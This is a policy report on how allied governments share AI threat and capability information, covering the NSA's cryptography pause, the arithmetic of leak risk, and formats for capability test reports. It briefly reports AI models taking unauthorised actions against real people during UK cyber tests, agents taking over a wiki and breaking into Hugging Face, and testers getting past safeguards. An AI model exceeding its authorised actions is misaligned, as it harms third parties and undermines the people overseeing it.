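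Official reviews have found similar problems in sharing information about cyber threats within the United States. In 2017 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the department kept classified and unclassified threat data in separate systems and lacked automated tools to work across them, which delayed analysis and sharing. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still listed limits on sharing classified information among the obstacles to warning companies that run critical infrastructure. These reviews are good evidence that classification slows warnings, but weaker evidence of overclassification, because nobody measured how many of the restrictions were unnecessary.

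### Holding on and letting go

The best-known case of a government keeping a software flaw secret too long is the one behind WannaCry, a malicious program that American and British officials have attributed to North Korea. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft. The agency warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen its tools, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's attack code. On May 12 WannaCry used that code to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts.

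Secrecy failed here because someone stole the secret from its originator, with no ally involved. But an earlier warning might not have saved every hospital. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's IT body had told hospitals in March and April to install the fix, and many had not. The hospitals did not know that a spy agency's working attack was in circulation, which would have been a good reason to install the fix that week.

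Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments released intelligence within weeks or even days of getting it. They published estimates of the coming invasion force, an alleged plan to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and warnings that Russia would fake a pretext. They could move quickly because they published their conclusions but withheld their sources, and because the information would soon have been worthless anyway. There is no public sign that they lost a source, though such a loss would be secret.

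The disclosures did not prevent the invasion or convince every ally. The head of France's armed forces said afterwards that French intelligence had expected Russia to choose other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. Both countries remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. A conclusion can be shared quickly without its evidence, but some recipients will wait for proof.

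### The pause in cryptography research

The US government has so far handled the cryptographic findings of 2026 more like the Windows flaw than the invasion plans, although it did warn the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

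*The New York Times* reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. According to the Reuters account in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 5 mentions restricted access and stronger safeguards but no pause. Reuters' sources say the NSA is also considering US security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, and a right to see significant code-breaking results first.

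Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in *Fortune* on December 4 for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She said nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument the next day. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. Sam Altman sided with the government, calling code-breaking a special case in which officials are right to decide "who sees what when".

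The NSA has a stronger historical case than its critics admit. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about 15 years. A pause also limits how many people and documents could leak, and a foreign service that stole a half-finished attack might finish it. But others sometimes rediscover such secrets within a few years. British government mathematicians had invented the essentials of public-key encryption by 1973, and American academics published their own version by 1977. The interval may be shorter now. One of Reuters' sources noted that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the pause gives defenders months at most, and only defenders who know about the problem can use that time.

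It is not public which allies the US government told, when it told them or whether it named the weak algorithms. The companies say in their statement that they reported to the US government, and they mention no other government. Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery through classified channels but has not said when. It published its own advice on the same day as the NSA, and its chief executive referred to "today's advisory", which suggests that it had some advance notice. According to Martin, the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, so Britain had probably received more than a bare warning. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

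Other European governments seem to have known less. EU countries worried that Washington was not giving them full information, according to Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), which relays an article in *Politico*. Their officials had to assess the risk and calm the public with little reliable information. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, opened its notice by discussing published research, which is consistent with having had no private briefing, though it might also have been hiding one. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) describes a fear among European officials and researchers that they will have to let American intelligence agencies judge whether their infrastructure is secure.

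Advice from different governments is hard to compare without the evidence. Germany's cybersecurity agency urged a fast and consistent move to new encryption, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026). Britain kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. France has the same date for sensitive systems and sees no immediate operational threat, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA et cryptographie* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, which know their own findings, plan to finish in the first half of 2027. They may have fewer old machines to replace than a national health service, but a government that has not seen those findings cannot tell whether that explains the gap of three years or more.

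Delaying a warning to an ally is risky even if nobody can break the encryption yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto*, points out that attackers already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. New encryption will not protect messages they have already recorded, so each month of delay adds to what they may eventually read.

The proposed clearances could make allied cooperation even harder. One of Reuters' sources said the US government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. The 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it excludes basic research that has no clear link to national security. The NSA would therefore probably need the companies' agreement or a new legal power.

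### The arithmetic of wider sharing

If ten governments hold a secret and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one leaks it that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, which is a good reason not to keep sensitive documents in circulation longer than necessary.

The leaks are unlikely to be independent. If all ten governments read reports on one portal, a single flaw in it could expose the secret everywhere. This dependence lowers the combined risk because the failures coincide, and if each government's risk is 1%, the combined risk can't exceed 10% anyway. Assuming that every government's risk is 1% is more dangerous than assuming independence, because a spy will look for the weakest recipient. If just one of the ten has a 10% risk, the total rises to about 18%. People may also take less care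 of a secret when so many others hold it that nobody could trace a leak to them.

American officials have grounds for this worry. *The Washington Post* reported in 2023 that Chinese military hackers had got deep into Japan's classified defence networks. But keeping a finding inside the United States does not make it safe either. The NSA lost its hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers, and in 2023 a junior American airman posted secret documents in an online chat group.

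Governments have to weigh the risk of a leak against the chance that attackers find the weakness themselves. Research on software flaws gives a rough range for that chance. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of a secret stock of flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data the same year, put rediscovery at 15% to 20%.

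Suppose an attack using the weakness would cost an unprepared country 10 units and a country that knows the method 5. A country that gets only a warning, telling it what to replace, loses 6. The table gives the expected loss across ten countries, adding the chance of a leak to the chance of rediscovery. (This slightly overstates the total, since both could happen.)

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Only one country is told anything | All ten get the method | One gets the method, nine get a warning |
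|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 6.4 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 14.8 | 12.4 |

Telling nobody else is better than giving everyone the method only when the chance of rediscovery is below about 8.5%, which lies between the two estimates. Both estimates date from before AI systems could search for flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI made their findings separately, which suggests that the rate is now higher, at least among leading developers. Neither estimate covers weaknesses in mathematics, so this is an argument by analogy.

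Sending the other nine a warning without the method does best in both rows, but that result depends on their acting on it. If they doubted the warning, as France and Germany did in 2022, and lost 9 units each, the expected loss at the higher rate would be about 18, and giving everyone the method would be better. So at least a few people in each country need to see the evidence.

### A warning for many and an annex for few

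An AI arrangement could therefore require the home government to write the unclassified warning before the secret report. The warning would state which systems are at risk, what operators should do and by when, how sure the sender is, and whom to call. It would carry a Traffic Light label, normally AMBER, and permission to pass it to any operator who needs it. If naming the weak component would guide attackers, the sender could instead name a larger group of components to replace. The NSA's instruction in December to remove several encryption methods may have worked this way, whether or not the agency intended it. The drawback is that operators may spend money replacing sound components.

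The method, the test results and any intelligence would go into a restricted annex. Each partner would name in advance two or three cleared experts who could read it but, at first, not take a copy. These experts could then tell their own government that the danger is real without explaining why. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) supports a similar split. It advises against giving the whole network of AI institutes pre-release test results or detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, but allows that trusted allies might receive them bilaterally and that less detailed incident reports could be shared more widely.

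Senders also need to know what a foreign court might do with a report. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence on the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The White House said the judgment would affect its decisions about sharing intelligence. In 2013 Parliament barred courts from ordering the disclosure of such material in similar cases and let judges in civil suits hear secret evidence in closed session. This reassured the Americans but disadvantaged claimants, who may never see the evidence against their case. A narrower rule would be enough for AI reports. A judge could read the annex in closed session after notifying the sender, and the limits on how regulators and courts may use a company's own report would also cover the annex.

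Trade secrets need protection in every country the report reaches, because a competitor will file its request wherever the law protects them least. American law exempts trade secrets from freedom of information requests and makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without authority. Britain also exempts them, unless the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy. Partners could agree to treat each report as confidential information from a foreign government, which many disclosure laws protect separately. Medicines regulators have a similar arrangement, under which the US Food and Drug Administration has been able since 2017 to give European regulators full inspection reports, including trade secrets, under a written confidentiality commitment. A developer should still have to mark the passages it considers secret, and it should not be able to mark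 as secret the existence of an incident or anything an operator needs to stop one.

Restrictions should lapse unless someone renews them. The White House adopted a similar rule for software flaws in 2017, requiring officials who keep a flaw secret to reconsider every year. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. For AI, restrictions might last 30 days for an incident annex and six months for a capability annex. A senior official other than the one who imposed a restriction could renew it by giving partners a written reason. When a restriction lapsed, the annex would go to response teams in the partner countries, not to the public, and details that identify a source would stay secret. Officials may renew restrictions out of habit, so the partners should publish how often restrictions are renewed.

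Intelligence agencies would keep a good deal under these rules, possibly including a first look at code-breaking results for the NSA. That look would need a time limit of, say, 72 hours for the NSA to object to the warning's wording, after which only a cabinet-level official could stop the warning from going to partners. An American president might still decide to keep a code-breaking method for the NSA's own use. Allies could accept that if they were warned in time to replace the encryption the method breaks.

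## Sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests

Partners that doubt a warning will want to see the evidence for it, and most evidence of a dangerous AI capability comes from tests. A home government can share a test result at several levels of detail, from a single word to the model itself. More detail lets a partner check more but also reveals more sensitive information.

### Six levels of detail

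| What the partner gets | What the partner can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on a danger threshold | Start preparing | That the capability exists |
| A score with its uncertainty | Judge how reliable the capability is and follow it over time | How far ahead the developer is |
| The test method | Judge what the score means and build a similar test | Ways to draw dangerous abilities out of a model |
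| Transcripts of the test | See how the model succeeded or why it failed | Working attack steps and some trade secrets |
| The test items | Run the same test on other models | The questions, which developers can then train on |
| Access to the model | Ask its own questions | The use of a dangerous tool |

The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a warning at the lowest level on June 22, 2026. Their three-page statement predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026) described the statement as light on details and mostly a repeat of standard advice, such as fixing faulty software quickly. A hospital's IT manager could follow the advice but would find little in the statement to show a finance director why this year was different. If all five agencies relied on the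 same American test results, their signatures reflect only one independent assessment.

A month later, British and American testers published scores for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It never managed to use any of them to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so with about 20. A partner can tell from these figures that Kimi K3 threatens small, badly defended networks but is well behind the frontier.

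Partners can use the test method to judge whether a test score means much. An attacker may also be able to use it to get the same behaviour out of the model, which is why Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods. Transcripts reveal even more, because a transcript of a successful attack is close to a set of instructions for repeating it.

Sharing test questions can make a test unreliable, because later models trained on leaked questions will score well without being any more capable. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI institute wrote for the international network, concludes that testers have to withhold a large proportion of their questions to reduce this risk substantially. Testers and developers therefore both have secrets to protect from each other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*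 (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside tests protect the testers' secrets poorly. For example, a developer that hosts the test on its own servers may be able to read the questions.

Of the levels of sharing, only access to the model lets a partner look for dangers nobody else has thought of. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, but a tester working with the safeguards off still has a hacking tool. The testing itself is also risky. During UK cyber tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and the institute later changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

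Thurnherr's paper sorts information by whether it includes a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or help someone misuse them. If neither is true, as with testing software and definitions of an incident, the UK and US institutes should share the information with the international network by default. If either is clearly true, they should keep it from the network for now. Unclear cases depend on national priorities.

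In this scheme, timing matters as much as detail, because a score that the network may not see before release moves to the case-by-case group on the day of release. This protects the developer, but partners don't have the result in the weeks before release, when it would help them most, since after release attackers have the model too. The paper also assumes that Britain and the United States both have privileged access to frontier models. It acknowledges that this could change, and by September 2026 it was changing for Britain.

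### Why a score means little by itself

Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same hacking task. One gives the model a single attempt and reports a 20% chance of success. The other gives it five attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the second institute reports about 67%. If both use a danger threshold of 50%, only the second institute alerts its partners, although neither has made a mistake.

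Over a whole set of tasks, the difference is usually smaller. A model that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 20% however often it tries. If a model averages 20% on single attempts, its five-attempt score can therefore range from 20% to 67%, and a partner cannot work it out from the average. The right number of attempts depends on the threat. Someone looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can keep retrying, while an intruder in a live network may be caught after one failure.

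The computing budget can matter even more. Testers usually set it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. No model finished the simulated network attack from the Kimi K3 test with fewer than 30 million tokens. The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Across the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

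Safeguards also change scores. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. A partner that tested the public versions would get refusals and might record them as failures. Both kinds of score are useful. Scores without safeguards estimate the danger if someone steals the model or gets past its filters, and scores with safeguards estimate what an ordinary user can do. But a government that compared one country's scores without safeguards to another's scores with them would rank the models wrongly.

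The model's name alone doesn't fully identify the system that was tested. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the international network's guidance for testers, warns that two companies hosting the same model may run it with materially different capabilities, for example because one compresses it to save money.

Luck can produce a gap between two models' scores, just as it can produce a jump from an old model to a new one, especially with only ten attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which by a standard formula is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%. One American model succeeded six times in ten, which is consistent with a rate of 31% to 83%, so the two ranges overlap. The average number of steps is better evidence of a gap, because every attempt counts toward it whether or not the model finishes.

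### What the joint tests found

The international network of AI institutes has run three joint tests to learn which differences in method matter. It held the first in San Francisco in November 2024 and the second in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network published the third, on agents, in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

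Singapore led a strand of testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) also names Japan as a leader. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the cybersecurity strand used American test software.

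In the cyber strand, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two freely available models, which the report calls E and F. They used two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode with 79 tasks and the much harder Cybench with 40. All the teams started with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and two main programming tools. Each team then varied different settings, such as the randomness of the model's answers, the wording of its instructions, its tools or its token limit.

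The choice of puzzles affected the success rate most. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode's puzzles and 10.5% on Cybench's. If one partner reported the first figure and another the second, both as "hacking ability", they would seem to be describing different models.

Most of the other changes had little effect on success. More randomness reduced Model E's success but hardly affected Model F's. (The report's closing summary reverses the two models, apparently by mistake.) Taking away one programming tool didn't significantly change success, because the models found ways around it. But on Intercode, without the Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. A tester with a tighter token limit might well have recorded a drop in capability.

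Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong file name. The best argument for letting at least one partner read transcripts is that anyone who saw only the scores would have attributed these failures to the model.

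The report found that doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and it advised testers to set the limit just past the point where more tokens stop helping. That is still good advice, but by 2026 UK AISI was finding that the latest models kept improving on its hacking tasks at limits above 100 million tokens. If an arrangement wrote a fixed token limit into its rules, testers would soon underestimate new models.

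Graders in the fraud and leaks strand disagreed about what counts as dangerous. The teams gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, then had people and two AI judges decide whether the models had behaved safely. One AI judge's ratings differed from the human graders' in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. People also found it hard to agree among themselves on, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. Two countries that answered this question differently would report different safety rates for identical behaviour.

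These tests show how sensitive scores are to settings. The statistical analysis does not separate the results by institute, so we can't tell how much two institutes would differ with the same settings. Because the cyber tests used models that anyone could download, they are also weak evidence on whether governments would share a result they wanted to keep secret.

### What the network has agreed

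In February 2026 the network listed the points its members agreed on. According to AISI, the members want testers to state the purpose of each test, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, include estimates of uncertainty and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The members had not agreed on how flexible a standard report form should be.

The guidance that followed in July covers comparability in more detail, and says testers should always use the same scoring rules when they compare models but may give each model different instructions. An instruction that suits one model can hold another back, and a test of the most a model can do has to bring out its best performance. NAAIMES also tells testers to keep full logs and record the model version, the company hosting it, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. They should adjust their methods on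 one set of questions and report results from another, because using the same questions for both can make the model look more capable than it is.

The network's guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade. It excludes tests of agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. A report on a dangerous hacking agent could need all of these. AISI says the network plans to work on agents next. In the United States, NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people. The network's guidance does not oblige members to share results, warn each other or arrange access to a model.

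Common methods also have a drawback, because institutes that use the same software and questions will tend to miss the same dangers. A second test then adds less than an independent one would. Thurnherr calls this a research "monoculture". Partners could reduce the risk by agreeing on a small shared set of tests for comparison and keeping their other tests different and private.

### The access disputes of 2026

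None of this helps an institute that cannot get access to the model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Mythos models, and Reuters reported that the company had to disable a version of Mythos. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials found similar capabilities in it. The Five Eyes warning came out in the same month as the order, so the US government was telling its allies to prepare for such models while restricting their access to one.

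The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get access to Mythos 5 until September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The suspension lasted only weeks, so it can explain only part of the delay.

Around the same time, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute and that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

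On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from British testers until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. British testers could presumably use the public versions, but those have safeguards that hide some of what the models can do.

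A senior US official gave *Politico* two reasons, that the companies are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The second can only describe recent practice, since NIST lists a pre-release model test that the British and American bodies ran jointly when both were still called AI safety institutes. The US government has a reasonable case for going first. It may need to decide on export restrictions before the model leaves the country, and each extra tester adds a risk of leaks. Its request, as reported, was for a delay, not a permanent ban.

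Britain's case is that a second tester may find what the first one missed. UK AISI has tested many frontier models before release, but its agreements with the companies are voluntary, so it has no legal right to test them. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with CAISI to find and fix weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. Losing British testers could therefore make American products less secure.

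The EU wants access for defence as well as oversight. ENISA helps countries respond to software flaws, and a model that can find those flaws before attackers do would be valuable to it. The EU has more legal power than Britain, because the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and demand access to them. But that power belongs to the Commission and its AI Office, and does not give ENISA early use of a model.

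The companies' own reasons are harder to establish, and neither replied to Kelly's request for comment. A company that needs the US government's permission to export has an obvious reason to grant the government's requests, and Anthropic had lost several weeks of business in June. Developers may also worry about leaks, or about models misbehaving during someone else's test, but nobody has reported that either worry determined what the companies did in September.

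It is unclear whether the request applied to the models both companies have released since. CAISI has a new name and perhaps a larger role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. If Washington keeps going first, its partners will care more about how long it takes than about the principle of its going first.

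The Kimi K3 test shows that British and American testers could still work together that summer. Moonshot is a Chinese company, so neither government had a developer of its own to protect. For American models, the closest equivalent would be for a few British staff to join the US tests. The US government would still get first access, the model would stay on American systems, and Britain would not have to rely on someone else's summary.

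### A model capability report

When a test result meets one of the capability triggers, the home government should send its partners a report in a standard form. The form below follows the network's advice on what to record and separates a widely shared warning from a restricted annex. The last column compares it with the public assessment of Kimi K3, probably the best recent example of such a report.

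| Field | Who fills it in | Where it goes | In the Kimi K3 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version and planned release date | Developer | Warning, unless the release is secret | Released July 16; free download of the weights due by July 27 |
| Whether it meets a danger threshold: yes, no or cannot rule it out | Home country's AI institute | Warning | No threshold, but "significantly below" the leading models |
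| What the tests measure and leave out | Whoever ran them | Annex, with a summary in the warning | Writing attacks and breaking into a network with no active defenders |
| Scores, numbers of tasks and attempts, and uncertainty | Whoever ran the tests | Annex | 1 of 10 full attacks; 17 of 32 steps on average |
| Tools, token limit, safeguards, and whether the score was still rising at the limit | Whoever ran the tests | Annex | 100 million tokens; US models' safeguards off; nothing on whether the score was still rising |
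| Faults, cheating, and signs that the model knew it was in a test | Whoever ran the tests | Annex | None given |
| Safeguards planned for release, and whether testers got past them | Developer, then the AI institute | Annex | Safeguards did not stop attempted attacks |
| What defenders should do, and by when | Home country's cyber agency | Warning | None given |
| What the sender has withheld, and why | Home government | Both | None given |
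| Who ran and paid for the tests, and limits on their access | AI institute | Both | Two government institutes; Moonshot's hosting limited the choice of tests |
| Disagreements | Partner institutes | Added to the annex | None given |

Most of the work would fall on the developer and the home country's institute, which already have most of these facts. Testers must be able to answer "cannot rule it out" on the threshold, or those who run out of time will feel pressure to choose "no". The field for faults is there because broken environments in the joint test made models look weaker than they were.

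The form has no space for test questions or working attacks. A partner that needs them can ask to send its cleared experts to see them. Partners that regularly contribute their own tests would have a good claim to such visits, much as countries that share virus samples expect something in return.

Timing cannot depend on the release date alone, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. As soon as a result meets a trigger, the home government should send a first version of the report with the threshold, the advice and whatever else it knows. The full report should reach partners at least a week before release. If the home country's institute wants to test first, it can do so before that week begins, and it can leave any unfinished fields blank and mark them as unfinished.

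The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that a week can be enough for a preliminary test. The two institutes published it on July 23, seven days after Moonshot released the model and four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. For an open-weight model, the date the weights are released matters more than the date the model is released, because once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them or force users to keep the safeguards on.

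The home government should update the report on the day of release, since developers often change a model or its safeguards at the last moment. It should also send a new version when better tools, a larger token budget or a way past the safeguards raises the score enough to change whether the model meets the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford an attack that needs 50 million tokens, even if the model stays the same. Partners could ask for a retest every six months while the model remains in use.

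## Choosing members, channels and deadlines

A home government with a report to share has to know which governments should get it, through what channel and how soon. Allied leaders spent much of the autumn of 2026 on these questions. By early December they had agreed on a lot of general language but few practical arrangements for sharing reports.

### What governments agreed in the autumn

On September 18 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened like-minded ministers to strengthen cooperation on AI safety, according to the Cabinet Office. Four days later he talked to G7 counterparts about an international AI safety organisation, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had suggested a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But when reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading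 the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). There is no public sign that ministers discussed who would report an incident to whom.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, were meanwhile gathering signatures for a joint statement, partly by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Carney agreed within ten minutes. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, asks governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The signatories also want United Nations members to explore an institution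 that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the closest any of the autumn's texts comes to proposing capability reports. The leaders of the United States, Britain, France, Japan and China were not among the original signatories.

| Date (2026) | Initiative | What it covers | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 18 | Canada's ministers' meeting | Cooperation on AI safety in general | Held; no known decision on reporting |
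| September 21 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Signed political statement |
| September 25 | US–China channel | A line between the two governments for AI incidents | Agreed in principle; still only planned on November 10 |
| October 13 | UK–Canada partnership | Sharing information on AI risks and capabilities | Agreed, without triggers or deadlines |
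| October 28 | Singapore's pilot | Voluntary sharing of failures and near misses | Proposed |
| November 9 | Paris Declaration | Early warning and timely sharing of serious incidents | Signed political commitment; mechanism still under study |
| Mid-November | Carney's proposal | Shared lessons from AI incidents | Proposed |

The UK–Canada partnership renews a 2024 agreement between the two countries' AI institutes. It adds regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, and the two governments will explore swapping staff and coordinating their tests. Singapore's proposal is looser. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested that interested countries and other parties simply start an AI incident reporting pilot, which CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) quotes as a "practical and flexible approach".

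The most specific text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine national leaders and nine companies signed in Paris on November 9. The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". That phrase could cover near misses and perhaps even a worrying test result. On how to share this information, however, they went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French AI safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth. CeSIA is right at least about reporting, because a government could honour the declaration without doing anything new.

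Finland and Norway followed up by signing in Paris, where Stubb took part by video, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), and both expect expert talks on Singapore's pilot. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Carney raised the subject again around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) found no mechanism or timetable in the Canadian account of the talks.

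At a G20 meeting in North Carolina, American officials and AI executives urged other countries to keep new regulation to a minimum. Solomon replied that Canada would protect its people "on our own terms", according to *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules* (Hemmadi, 2026). The US government might still accept incident reporting more readily than regulation, since it agreed to an incident-reporting channel with China a few weeks later.

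### Five structures

| Structure | Speed | Reach | Ability to carry secrets | Dependence on Washington | Survival of a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | Quick to sign and use | Two countries at a time | Good where a security agreement exists | Total for the US agreement, low for the rest | Weak; either side can drop a memorandum |
| Five Eyes channel | Fast, and already running | Five countries | Very good | Very high | Strong |
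| Network of AI institutes | Slow; no duty officers | Nine countries and the EU | Poor across the whole network | High, for access to models | Moderate |
| Hub at the OECD | Months to set up | 38 countries | Poor | Moderate | Strong |
| New treaty secretariat | Probably years to set up, then fast | Whoever ratifies | None until built | Low in law, high in practice | Strong on paper |

Bilateral agreements are the easiest to start. In December 2025 Canada signed digital memorandums covering AI with the EU, Germany and the UK, but announced none with the United States, according to CFJC Today's *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers’ meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals* (2025). The *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) followed in April. But the number of agreements needed grows quickly as countries join. Linking every pair among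 twenty countries would take 190 agreements (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and for nearly all of them the most important is the one with the United States.

The Five Eyes countries already have a channel for sharing secrets. But it would have missed some of the victims of 2026, since it includes Australia but not Germany, where OpenAI's agents took over a wiki. The other members also depend on American goodwill. After New Zealand barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports in the mid-1980s, the United States cut back the intelligence it shared with New Zealand, which kept the ban anyway.

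The AI institutes have the people best able to understand a capability report, but they have neither the overnight staff nor the secure systems needed to pass on an urgent warning. Their network survived the change of US administration in 2025, though both the network and its American member have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The Paris signatories want the network to make test results easier to compare. That is a sensible job for it, but another body would have to pass on urgent warnings.

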